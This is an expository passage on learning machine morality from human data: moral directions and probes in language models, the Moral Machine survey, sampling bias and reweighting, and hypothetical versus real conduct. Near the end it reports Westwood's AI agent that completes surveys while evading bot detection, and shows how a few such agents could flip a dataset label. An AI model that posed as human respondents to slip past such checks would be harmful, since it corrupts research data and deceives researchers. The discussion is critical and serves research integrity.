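Some people regard certain acts as forbidden whatever the benefits, and a weighted sum cannot represent this. Suppose a builder wants a transplant program never to let a patient buy a place at the top of the waiting list, and gives such a sale a penalty of 100 points. If each year of life is worth 0.1 points, a bribe that funded 1,000 extra years of life for other patients would cancel the penalty, and a larger bribe would outweigh it. Raising the penalty to a million points only increases the size of the bribe needed. An infinite penalty would make any option with even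 a tiny chance of involving a bribe infinitely bad, so the program could no longer distinguish a small risk from a certainty.

The usual fix is a separate rule that removes forbidden options before the program weighs the rest. Such a rule is easy to read and needs no data if the builder writes it. Learning it from people's choices is harder, because someone who rejects every bribe in a questionnaire may have an absolute rule or may just not have been offered a large enough one. The builder must also decide how likely a breach has to be before the rule applies, and what the program should do if every option breaks a rule. People may also disagree about which values are absolute. Keswani and colleagues note that fairness can be a fixed constraint for some people and an adjustable consideration for others.

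A weighted sum also needs an exchange rate between values, such as one dependent for four years of life. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. One test is to take someone who cannot choose between two patients and add a month to the years the first would gain. If the patients had been exactly equal, the extra month would decide the choice, but many people still could not choose. The Bradley-Terry model treats the original hesitation as equality, so the extra month shifts its prediction towards the first patient.

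A builder can avoid exchange rates by keeping the values separate and ranking one option above another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on one. This rule is easy to understand but often gives no answer, as with the driver's two routes. If each value is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, one option will win on every value half the time when there are two values, but only once in 32 cases when there are six. The questionnaire also has to let people answer "I can't compare these", because a forced choice hides their difficulty in comparing the options. Four of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted more information before they could make a firm judgement.

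Context can also reverse a moral judgement. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I kill?" and "Should I kill time?", and found that context significantly changed their answers. For example, the students mostly approved of helping, but disapproved of helping a thief.

Suppose a builder describes acts with two features, whether the act helps someone and whether that person is a thief. Helping an old man should score higher than ignoring him, so the weight on helping must be positive. But helping a thief should score lower than ignoring the thief, so the same weight must be negative. The builder can resolve this conflict by adding a third feature that equals 1 only when the act helps a thief. With a weight of 1 on helping and −2 on the new feature, helping an old man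 adds 1 point and helping a thief subtracts 1.

The number of such combinations grows quickly. Six features form 15 pairs, while 20 form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A builder may need the groups of three, since most people would probably help a thief who was bleeding to death. Each combination needs examples in the data, and a list of 1,000 weights is nearly unreadable. If-then rules can represent context more naturally, but Keswani and colleagues suspect that covering every moral situation would take too many of them. They suggest combining the two, so that the program uses weights when no rule decides the case.

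Neural networks can learn combinations of features that nobody has listed, but they need a great deal of data, and people cannot interpret the resulting model. Keswani and colleagues doubt that explanations added afterwards would create much trust, because the network does not reach its decisions the way the people it imitates do.

### Directions inside language models

Language models are neural networks and handle context much better than a short list of features does. A language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, known as its internal activity, and bases its predictions on them. No designer decided what each number should stand for. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and produces 3,584 numbers for each word or word fragment at every layer.

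Researchers try to interpret this activity by looking for directions in it. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number, that gives a high total for one kind of text and a low one for another. A moral direction therefore also produces a weighted sum, but of features learned in training rather than chosen by a builder.

Schramowski and colleagues looked for a moral direction in BERT, an early language model. They chose verbs for good, bad and neutral acts, put them into questions such as "Should I lie?", and calculated the direction along which BERT's numbers for the questions varied most, which accounted for about 26% of the variation. They used this direction to score other phrases from −1 to 1, with "killing people" at −1. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with those of 234 people online, where 1 would be a perfect match.

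BERT's direction handled some changes of context well. "Killing" scored −0.9 and "killing time" 0.4. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as low as "eating humans" at −0.7, although the students were evenly split about eating meat and most online participants approved of it. The direction also depended on the researchers' choice of verbs. When they started from random verbs, they found either a moderate correlation with people's answers or none. They warned that such models should not be used to give moral advice.

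Later researchers looked for several directions instead of one. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for each concern, they took a model's average activity for scenarios about that concern and subtracted its average for other scenarios. They tested 14 models, seven of which had only learned to predict text, with no later training in how to answer. In those seven, all five directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with the concern from comparison posts, so the pattern comes from learning to predict text. The separation was sometimes weak. The researchers required a direction to rank a labelled post above a comparison post at least 55% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

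These directions distinguish kinds of moral concern, not right from wrong. For example, a story about torturing a dog and a story about rescuing one are both about care.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared such directions in a small open model, adding liberty as a sixth concern. It measured their similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, against 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including verb tense and topic. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common. This may be morality, but the experiment did not rule out the emotional charge of the moral sentences.

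Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. If the model represented a dilemma as a simple mixture of its two concerns, the directions for those concerns would account for nearly all of the dilemma's direction, but on average they accounted for about 12%. The remainder may represent the conflict itself, as Reblitz-Richardson suggests, but it may also reflect the wording of the scenarios, since there were only 20 for each pair of concerns.

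Reblitz-Richardson found these directions with probes. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict a label, such as "care" or "acceptable", from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activity contains enough information to predict the label, at least for texts like those in the test. Its success does not show that the model uses this information when it answers, or that the labels are morally correct.

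*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) shows that a probe can predict the correct verdict from a model's activity even when the model itself answers wrongly. Shi asked three open models whether acts were acceptable, sometimes mentioning a social rule and sometimes asking about the effects on the people involved. One probe learned to predict the correct verdict, and another learned to predict which kind of question the model had received. On the main test set, both probes were right every time, but Qwen2.5-7B's own answers matched the correct verdicts in only 61% of cases.

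Shi then wrote 32 test questions with new wording. The probe for the kind of question was right on only 59% of them, while a simple keyword search was right on 75%. Much of the probe's earlier success had apparently come from the wording of the original questions. This test did not cover the probe for verdicts, but a builder should test any moral probe on new wording in the same way.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's answers by adding it to the model's internal activity as it runs, which is called steering. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along five directions each, and in 68 of the 70 combinations the answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily with the strength of the steering. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) let a user choose how much weight a model should give to utilitarianism and to duty, and adjust the model's activity along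 two directions to match.

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's judgements, but not that the model depends on that direction. In Shi's experiment, steering along the direction for the kind of question changed Qwen's judgements about 2.3 times as much as steering along random directions. But removing that direction and the one for verdicts had almost no selective effect on the judgements, perhaps because the model holds the same information in several places. A builder who deletes a model's direction for some prejudice may therefore still get prejudiced answers.

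## Choosing whose behaviour to record, and in which situations

Suppose a bus company wants its driverless buses to treat late passengers decently. It uses its app to ask people whether a driver should wait for someone who is running for the bus. Bias can enter these data in three ways. The people who use the app may be younger than other passengers. The questions may all describe a healthy adult on a sunny morning, and never a child trying to catch the last bus at night. If the app accepts only "wait" or "drive off", nobody can say that the driver should wait for ten seconds.

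Bias in the choice of people and bias in the choice of situations need separate remedies. Even a perfectly representative sample of passengers would not have considered the child at night, and asking about the child is of limited use if only young people answer.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest collection of moral choices came from the Moral Machine website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors between June 2016 and December 2017. The visitors came from 233 countries, dependencies and territories, and could use the site in ten languages.

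Each visitor saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 character types, including babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals and dogs.

A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six differences twice each: gender, age, fitness, social status, number of characters, and humans against pets. The website also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This variation let the researchers estimate how much each attribute changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features of the dilemma.

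Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for old ones, so visitors choosing between them spared the young about three times out of four. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Respondents from Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those from Southern countries had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference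 for sparing humans over pets. Respondents from countries with greater economic inequality tended to favour high-status characters more.

These visitors chose themselves. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, but are somewhat reassured that the answers follow known cultural differences. The more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, the more its visitors' answers differed from Americans' (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that people were not clicking at random, but it would not reveal a bias that visitors everywhere share. If young technology enthusiasts favoured the young more than other people do, and by the same amount in every country, the differences between countries would stay the same.

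The situations were also unusual. Every death was certain, and no victim was the visitor's relative. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, point out that philosophers design such dilemmas to be finely balanced so that they expose tensions between theories, and argue that the dilemmas cannot test whether a machine is ethical. A car trained on them would also not learn ordinary driving decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

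### Allowing people to answer "treat them equally"

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group a self-driving car should save. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice hid a wish to treat everyone equally. They put simplified questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, recruited to resemble the two populations. About half had to say which of two groups a car should save, and the rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

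When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other difference except the number of lives. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want cars to discriminate by race.

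Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality. The first two answers mentioned killing, while the equality answer referred only to treating lives equally. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral wording in a second study, describing the car as deciding whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% of people still wanted cars to ignore gender.

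The reply also included unpublished data from the original website. After making their 13 decisions, 585,531 visitors had adjusted sliders to show how much each difference should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common position was the midpoint for gender and fitness, but not for age, number of lives or obeying the law. The only clear reversal was for social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. The slider data are not fully independent of the dilemma decisions, because each slider started at a position estimated from that visitor's earlier forced choices.

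"Treat them equally" also doesn't tell a car what to do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced it with rules that ignore personal characteristics: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants preferred such a rule 90% of the time when the victims differed in gender and 74% when they differed in status, but only 41% when one was a child and the other elderly. The sample is small, but the result suggests that most of the preference for women came from the forced choice, while many people do want cars to spare children.

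The same problem affects dilemmas that don't involve cars. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, took 307 two-way dilemmas and added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. Five people judged each dilemma. They chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, but rarely in cases about safety. A builder who offers only two answers may therefore record a preference that most people would abandon if offered a better option.

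### Whose morality Delphi learned

Delphi learned from the judgements of paid online workers. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. Delphi could answer only "good", "bad" or "neutral", so they rewrote the items as sets of differently worded statements and averaged the results.

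On the first questionnaire, Delphi's answers ranked personal autonomy first, religious purity second and the community last. On the second, they ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. On the third, which measures utilitarian views, they agreed with every statement that all people's welfare matters equally, but with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good.

Records of who had labelled Delphi's training data were incomplete. The labellers who were recorded matched the usual profile of American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These workers are younger and better educated than the American population, with lower incomes and a smaller share of non-white people. Other research has found that liberals are over-represented among them. In earlier surveys, younger, better-educated and liberal people were more likely to give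 answers much like Delphi's. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to reflect the views of the groups that supplied most of its labels.

The evidence is indirect, because Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi with published findings about such groups rather than with the workers' own questionnaire answers. Some results also don't fit. People who rely mainly on autonomy tend to see nothing wrong with a disgusting act that harms nobody, but Delphi condemned all five examples, including a family that ate its dog after a car had killed it. It also condemned 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

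Fraser and colleagues suspect that combining several workers' answers into one label removed much of the diversity in the data. For example, Delphi classified abortion as acceptable, although 39% of Americans in a 2021 poll thought it should be illegal in all or most cases.

### Reddit quarrels and Japanese public baths

Many moral datasets come from Reddit, a discussion site whose American users are younger and more often male than the US population. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Few commenters give their age or gender, so for one test the researchers estimated both from the other forums where each person had posted. A forum's commenters may differ from Reddit's users in general, and researchers need to know the size of a skew to correct for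 it.

The situations are skewed too, because people post about quarrels in which they feel unsure or hope for support, and they tell only their own side. Because models might have memorised the forum's verdicts, Russo and colleagues then rewrote the posts and kept only those that a language model never identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 of 22,451. They also discarded verdicts that everyone or nobody was at fault, so that each remaining verdict was that the behaviour was either acceptable or unacceptable.

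Collecting data in another language can change which situations are recorded, as well as whose judgements. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) contains 77,896 examples written and checked by Japanese crowdworkers. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the Japanese labels on everyday acts 94% of the time, but several of its mistakes involved local customs. The workers objected to someone who sang the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, and to a parent who took a child to a public bath to practise swimming kicks, but GPT-4o labelled both acceptable. Translating an English dataset would probably not have revealed these mistakes, because few English-speaking workers would have thought to write about public baths.

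JETHICS still follows the design of an earlier English dataset, including its categories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three or four workers checked each example, and the researchers dropped examples that split the workers evenly. The dataset may therefore show more agreement than exists in Japan. Takeshita and Rzepka warn that it may also contain gender bias and does not fully reflect Japanese morality.

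### Reweighting a skewed sample

If a builder knows how a sample differs from the population, they can give more weight to the groups it under-represents. Suppose that 1,000 people answer the bus company's question about waiting for a late passenger. People under 45 make up 80% of the sample but half the population. Among them, 70% approve of waiting, compared with 40% of people 45 and over.

Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

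| Group | Answers | Approvals | Weight | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 800 | 560 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 350 |
| 45 and over | 200 | 80 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | | 550 |

The raw approval rate is 64% and the corrected one is 55%. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on only 200 people. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

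1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

(It is a coincidence that 640 people also approved.) The margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had been 45 or over, each would have had a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would have been about 78.

Awad and colleagues made this kind of correction for their American visitors, using gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This makes it less likely that the surplus of young men produced the main American results.

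Reweighting assumes that the recorded members of each group answer like those who weren't recorded. Suppose only a tenth of people aged 45 and over use the bus company's app. These are mostly commuters who hate delays, and 40% of them approve of waiting, while 60% of the other nine-tenths would approve. The true figure for the older group is then 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 58%. If the younger respondents are typical of their group, the true figure for the population is halfway between 70% and 58%, which is 64%. The raw figure matched this by luck, so reweighting made the estimate less accurate.

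The weight of 2.5 makes each older commuter count for more, but it doesn't add the opinions of older people who never opened the app. A million more answers from app users would reduce the margin of error without correcting this bias. If the company knew how many people in the whole population commute, it could weight by that as well, but it would still miss any difference it had not thought to measure. It would be better to choose older people at random, approach them by post or in person, and keep trying those who don't reply at first.

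### When groups disagree

The younger and older passengers would disagree about late arrivals even if the sample were perfect. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about a machine's values instead of its ethics, because people then have to say whose values they are. A builder can average the groups' answers, train a separate model for each group, or keep the whole spread of answers.

One argument for using a single average for everyone is that young and old people ride the same bus, which must either wait or leave. A single average also counts everyone's answer equally. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) took this approach with 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, averaging the weights implied by each person's choices.

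Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show mathematically in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging people's weights gives a minority less influence than its size suggests. Suppose that 80% of people care only about saving more lives and 20% care only about saving the young. The averaged weights are 0.8 and 0.2. When the two aims conflict, the minority's preferred option wins only if the difference in age is more than four times as large as the difference in lives, with both on comparable scales. If the differences are equally likely to point in any direction, as the paper assumes, this happens in about 16% of disputes, not 20%. The minority's share falls much further when the groups' views are nearly opposite.

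People might also exaggerate their preferences to pull the average towards them. Feffer and colleagues find that whenever both groups settle on a stable strategy, the majority wins every dispute. Casual visitors to a website are unlikely to coordinate like this, but organised groups might if the results decided a real policy. One alternative is to pick a person at random for each dispute and follow their preferences. The minority would then win 20% of the time, and nobody would gain by lying, but the car could end up following an extremist's preferences.

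Separate models let each group live by its own standards, which is attractive when the groups live apart. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives each country its own 24 weights, estimated from the Moral Machine data, and then checks which common policies each country would approve. A country approves a policy if it agrees with the policy on more than half of the dilemmas about which it has a strong opinion. This keeps the countries' views separate but still makes it possible to search for a policy that many of them could accept.

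But people from different groups often mix. France is in the Southern cluster and Germany in the Western one, so a car with national settings might change its priorities when it crosses the border. People within a country also disagree, and dividing them into smaller groups leaves fewer answers for training each model. A separate model for each group may also preserve local prejudices, such as a stronger preference for sparing rich people where inequality is high.

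Keeping the spread of answers suits a machine that gives advice, because it can report that 55% of people would wait for the late passenger and 45% would not. Russo and colleagues found that language models reproduced the spread closely when nearly all commenters agreed about a quarrel, but badly when commenters were almost evenly divided. In the divided cases, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points on average, because the models tended to give the same verdict every time. Prompting the models with the values that people usually mention on that topic improved the match considerably.

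Fraser and colleagues object that a machine can't act on a spread of answers until someone chooses a rule for turning it into a decision. Even so, a builder who stores every answer, along with the group each person belongs to, can calculate an average or train separate models later, which isn't possible if only the majority's verdict was kept.

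## Checking whether recorded answers match real conduct

Most moral data are answers to imagined cases. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged hypothetical car crashes, and the workers who labelled Delphi's examples judged written descriptions. Anyone building a machine to act as people do has to check whether such answers match people's conduct. The match matters less if the machine is meant to copy people's judgements, but the builder still has to know that the respondents were paying attention.

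### Comparing answers with acts

Suppose a researcher asks 100 students whether they would hand in a lost wallet, and 60 say yes. A month later the researcher leaves a wallet where each student will find it, and 60 hand it in. The rates match exactly, but the answers could still be useless for predicting who hands in a wallet:

| Answer | Handed it in | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes (60 students) | 36 | 24 |
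| Said no (40 students) | 24 | 16 |

In both rows, 60% of the students handed in the wallet. In a different class of 100 students, 80 might say yes and only 50 hand it in, all from those 80. Their answers would overstate the class's honesty by 30 percentage points but still help predict who is honest.

The researcher can also compare cases by putting £5 in some wallets and £100 in others. If students say they would return the wallet more often when it holds the larger sum, but in practice return it less often, the questionnaire is misleading about the effect of money. This comparison matters most to a builder who is estimating feature weights, because the weights come from differences between cases.

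### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared answers with conduct, both in overall rates and for each individual. They adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. First, 208 students completed an online questionnaire with ten imagined dilemmas of this kind, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save more.

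One to two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards. Fifteen students did not turn up and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, which left 192. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

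Of the students who faced real mice, 84% pressed the button, but only 66% of those who imagined the mice said they would. A builder who recorded only the majority's answer would have correctly predicted what most students did, but one who used the imagined answers to estimate how many people would act would have underestimated the share by 18 percentage points.

To compare individuals, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, the number by which the odds of pressing the button are multiplied for each step up the questionnaire's scale. An odds ratio of 1 means no link. It was 2.14 for the imagined mice (statistically significant) and 1.35 for the real ones (not significant). They concluded that answers to imagined dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. However, students who had approved more strongly of sacrificing one for many had fewer doubts about the real choice, felt less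 uncomfortable and, if they pressed the button, did so sooner.

On average, the students reported having been 55% sure that no shocks would come, though only 12 had been certain. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results, and most students felt very uncomfortable. Even so, someone who thinks the shocks are probably fake is not making quite the same choice as someone who expects the mice to suffer.

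### The dispute over the mice

Four groups of psychologists published commentaries, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered them in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* Evans and Brandt (2019) made the most damaging point, that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another do not show that the two links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant.

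The published figures allow a rough check. The natural logarithms of 2.14 and 1.35 are 0.76 and 0.30. Dividing each by its test statistic (2.17 and 0.83) gives its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, which is 0.35 for the imagined mice and 0.36 for the real ones. The difference between the logarithms is 0.46, and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.35² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.50

The difference is therefore about 0.9 standard errors from zero, while researchers usually look for about two. The same figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real mice, so the true link could be zero or as strong as the one for imagined mice.

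Bostyn and Roets accepted that their experiment could not settle whether the links differ. They had planned it around the students who faced real mice, and estimated that it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. But they maintained that it had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as 2.14 among the students who faced real mice. The width of the confidence interval suggests that 97% is too optimistic.

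Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, objected to comparing individuals, since psychologists use these dilemmas mainly to find out why people judge one case differently from another. For example, most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Bostyn and Roets replied that differences between people are worth studying too. Plunkett and Greene have the stronger argument for a builder who is estimating weights, but they leave open whether the features of a case that change people's judgements also change what they do.

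*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) reports experiments in which participants could intervene so that one child rather than five in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal. Some participants could do this by clicking a switch, and others by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, as in the footbridge case. Significantly fewer people judged the dragging permissible, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people actually intervened. They warn that this does not prove the rates were equal. If the result holds up, someone who built a model from the judgements would give the method of harm too much weight when predicting conduct.

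An earlier experiment with the same meals also produced the opposite error to the one with the mice:

| Experiment | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, electric shocks | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets answered that the children gained overall, since the meals existed only because of the experiment. They added that the children were far away and would feel the effect weeks later. These are good reasons to expect different behaviour, but they also mean that a builder cannot correct every dataset by adding 18 points.

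Colman and colleagues also objected that the mouse experiment did not measure whether people thought pressing the button was right. It compared the students' conduct with their own ratings of different dilemmas and with other students' predictions. In the photograph experiment, people's judgements of whether the act was right were related to what they did.

Michał Białek and two colleagues did not dispute the findings. According to Bostyn and Roets, they argued that few people ever face such a dilemma but many judge those who do, and that imagined cases are a good way to study those judgements. Bostyn and Roets agreed with this argument. It would reassure someone building a machine that has to act in ways onlookers accept.

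### Real shocks to people

*Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. The 438 participants first answered traditional imagined dilemmas. Two weeks later, each entered a room where three confederates, who were working with the researchers, sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Some participants had to redirect the shock up close and others could do it from a distance, but this made no difference to their choices.

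This time, answers to the imagined dilemmas did predict behaviour. The published version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), adds a second experiment, bringing the total to 794 participants, and describes the prediction as moderate. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

Bostyn and Roets had earlier equated an odds ratio of 2.14 with a correlation of about 0.21. If half of a group say they would redirect a shock and half actually do, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those who said yes redirect it, as do 40% of those who said no. Predictions based on their answers would be wrong for 40% of the group, compared with 50% for guessing.

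The experiments with people are better evidence of a link because they had more participants and the harm was real. They do not contradict the experiment with mice, which was too imprecise to rule out a modest link. The two projects differed in their victims, shocks and number of participants, so we cannot tell from them whether people predict themselves better when the victims are human. A builder can reasonably conclude that answers about imagined situations contain some information about conduct, but one person's answers cannot replace watching what that person does.

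Part of the weakness may come from measuring conduct only once. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, points out that many studies rely on a single act, which is a noisy measure of how someone usually behaves. Suppose the true correlation between people's principles and their usual conduct is 0.5. The questionnaire in the mouse experiment had a reliability of 0.86, which means that about 86% of the variation in its scores was not noise. If the reliability of a single act is 0.3, the researchers should expect to observe a correlation of

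0.5 × √(0.86 × 0.3) ≈ 0.25

Recording several acts by each person would bring the observed figure closer to 0.5.

More detailed questions may also help. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which people's answers differed more from their conduct when the description gave them less context.

The participants who could shock people made the choice twice, and watched the shocks in between. About a third changed their decision the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. A dataset that listed only the acts would make these people look inconsistent, although many were following a fairness principle that depends on what has already happened.

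### When conduct misleads

Recording only acts can also mislead a builder. In the mouse experiment, the experimenter stayed in the room while the student decided. People who are being watched have a reputation to protect, so a camera in a lost-property office may record more honesty than there is on an empty street, and a robot trained on those recordings would learn how people behave on camera.

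Bostyn and colleagues speculate that the wish to look virtuous affects people's answers to imagined dilemmas more than it affects their actions. Anonymous questionnaires may reduce this effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no sign that online participants change their answers to suit the researcher. In one of its experiments, researchers asked 752 American adults about a vet who makes animals suffer to develop cures, and tried to push some of them towards one answer and some towards the other.

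Researchers can also study conduct without watching anyone. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a task in which online workers predicted coin flips and earned a reward for each correct prediction they reported, so they could earn more by lying. If workers report 600 correct predictions out of 1,000, when about 500 would be expected by chance, they probably lied on about 100 of the roughly 500 flips they got wrong, or about 20%. This method estimates how often the group lies when unobserved, but it cannot identify particular lies.

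Temptation is another difficulty. Colman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people said they would give up more money to spare others from mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Their conduct shows more accurately what people do when money is at stake. But many of them might say they had given in to temptation and that their earlier answer was the better guide to how a machine should behave.

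What people do also depends on the options they have. A student who keeps a found wallet because the only police station is ten miles away may care as much about its owner as one who lives next door to the station and hands it in. If the dataset omits the distance, a model will rate the first student as less honest. The dataset will also contain the same record for a student who returns the wallet in the hope of a reward and one who never thought of a reward.

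Participants in the human experiments gave very different reasons for their choices. Some refused to redirect the shock because they would not actively harm anyone. One thought the two people at least had each other, while the third was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Another preferred to leave the matter to fate and avoid responsibility. All these reasons favour leaving the shock where it was, but they would lead to different choices if the third person had a friend beside them.

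Conduct in a laboratory may be a poor guide to conduct elsewhere. Vives and Caspar (2025) argue in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* that psychologists have often sacrificed realism for experimental control. For example, few people ever decide who gets an electric shock, and those who do so in an experiment know that a researcher has approved it.

### Careless, fraudulent and artificial answers

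Some respondents click at random to finish sooner, which distorts the results most on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 1,000 people say whether it is acceptable to trip a stranger for fun. If 900 read the question and 2% of them approve, there are 18 approvals. If the other 100 click at random, they add about 50. The approval rate rises from 2% to about 6.8%, and almost three-quarters of the approvals come from people who clicked at random.

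Researchers catch some of these respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer or do a simple sum. They can also check whether a group's answers show a well-known pattern. *Online panels in social science research* (2019), which compared sources of online participants, included the trolley and footbridge cases. People are reliably more willing to divert the trolley than to push someone, so a group that shows no difference between the two cases has probably not read them carefully.

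These checks work less well against answers generated by artificial intelligence. A language model can do the sum, and its training data probably includes the footbridge dilemma. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the agent's answers were indistinguishable from a person's and it evaded detection. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

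A few such agents could change a label. Suppose 456 of 950 people (48%) find an act acceptable. If someone adds 50 artificial respondents that all approve, the count becomes 506 of 1,000, and the act's label changes to acceptable in a dataset that keeps only the majority verdict.

Westwood showed that an agent can do this, but not that many already do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and conflate separate risks. A later analysis, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found that chatbots had not yet done so. Two of its authors work for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and a third used to advise the company, but an outside researcher who studies survey fraud called the work rigorous. The result could go out of date quickly, because using agents to complete surveys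 for money becomes more attractive as they get cheaper.

The Association for Psychological Science describes evidence, collected by a researcher named Litman, that survey fraud is already a worldwide business in which people fill out surveys for pay. They exchange advice on getting into surveys and buy and sell the identification numbers of Mechanical Turk workers. Litman found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Their answers to a subtle moral question are unlikely to be useful.

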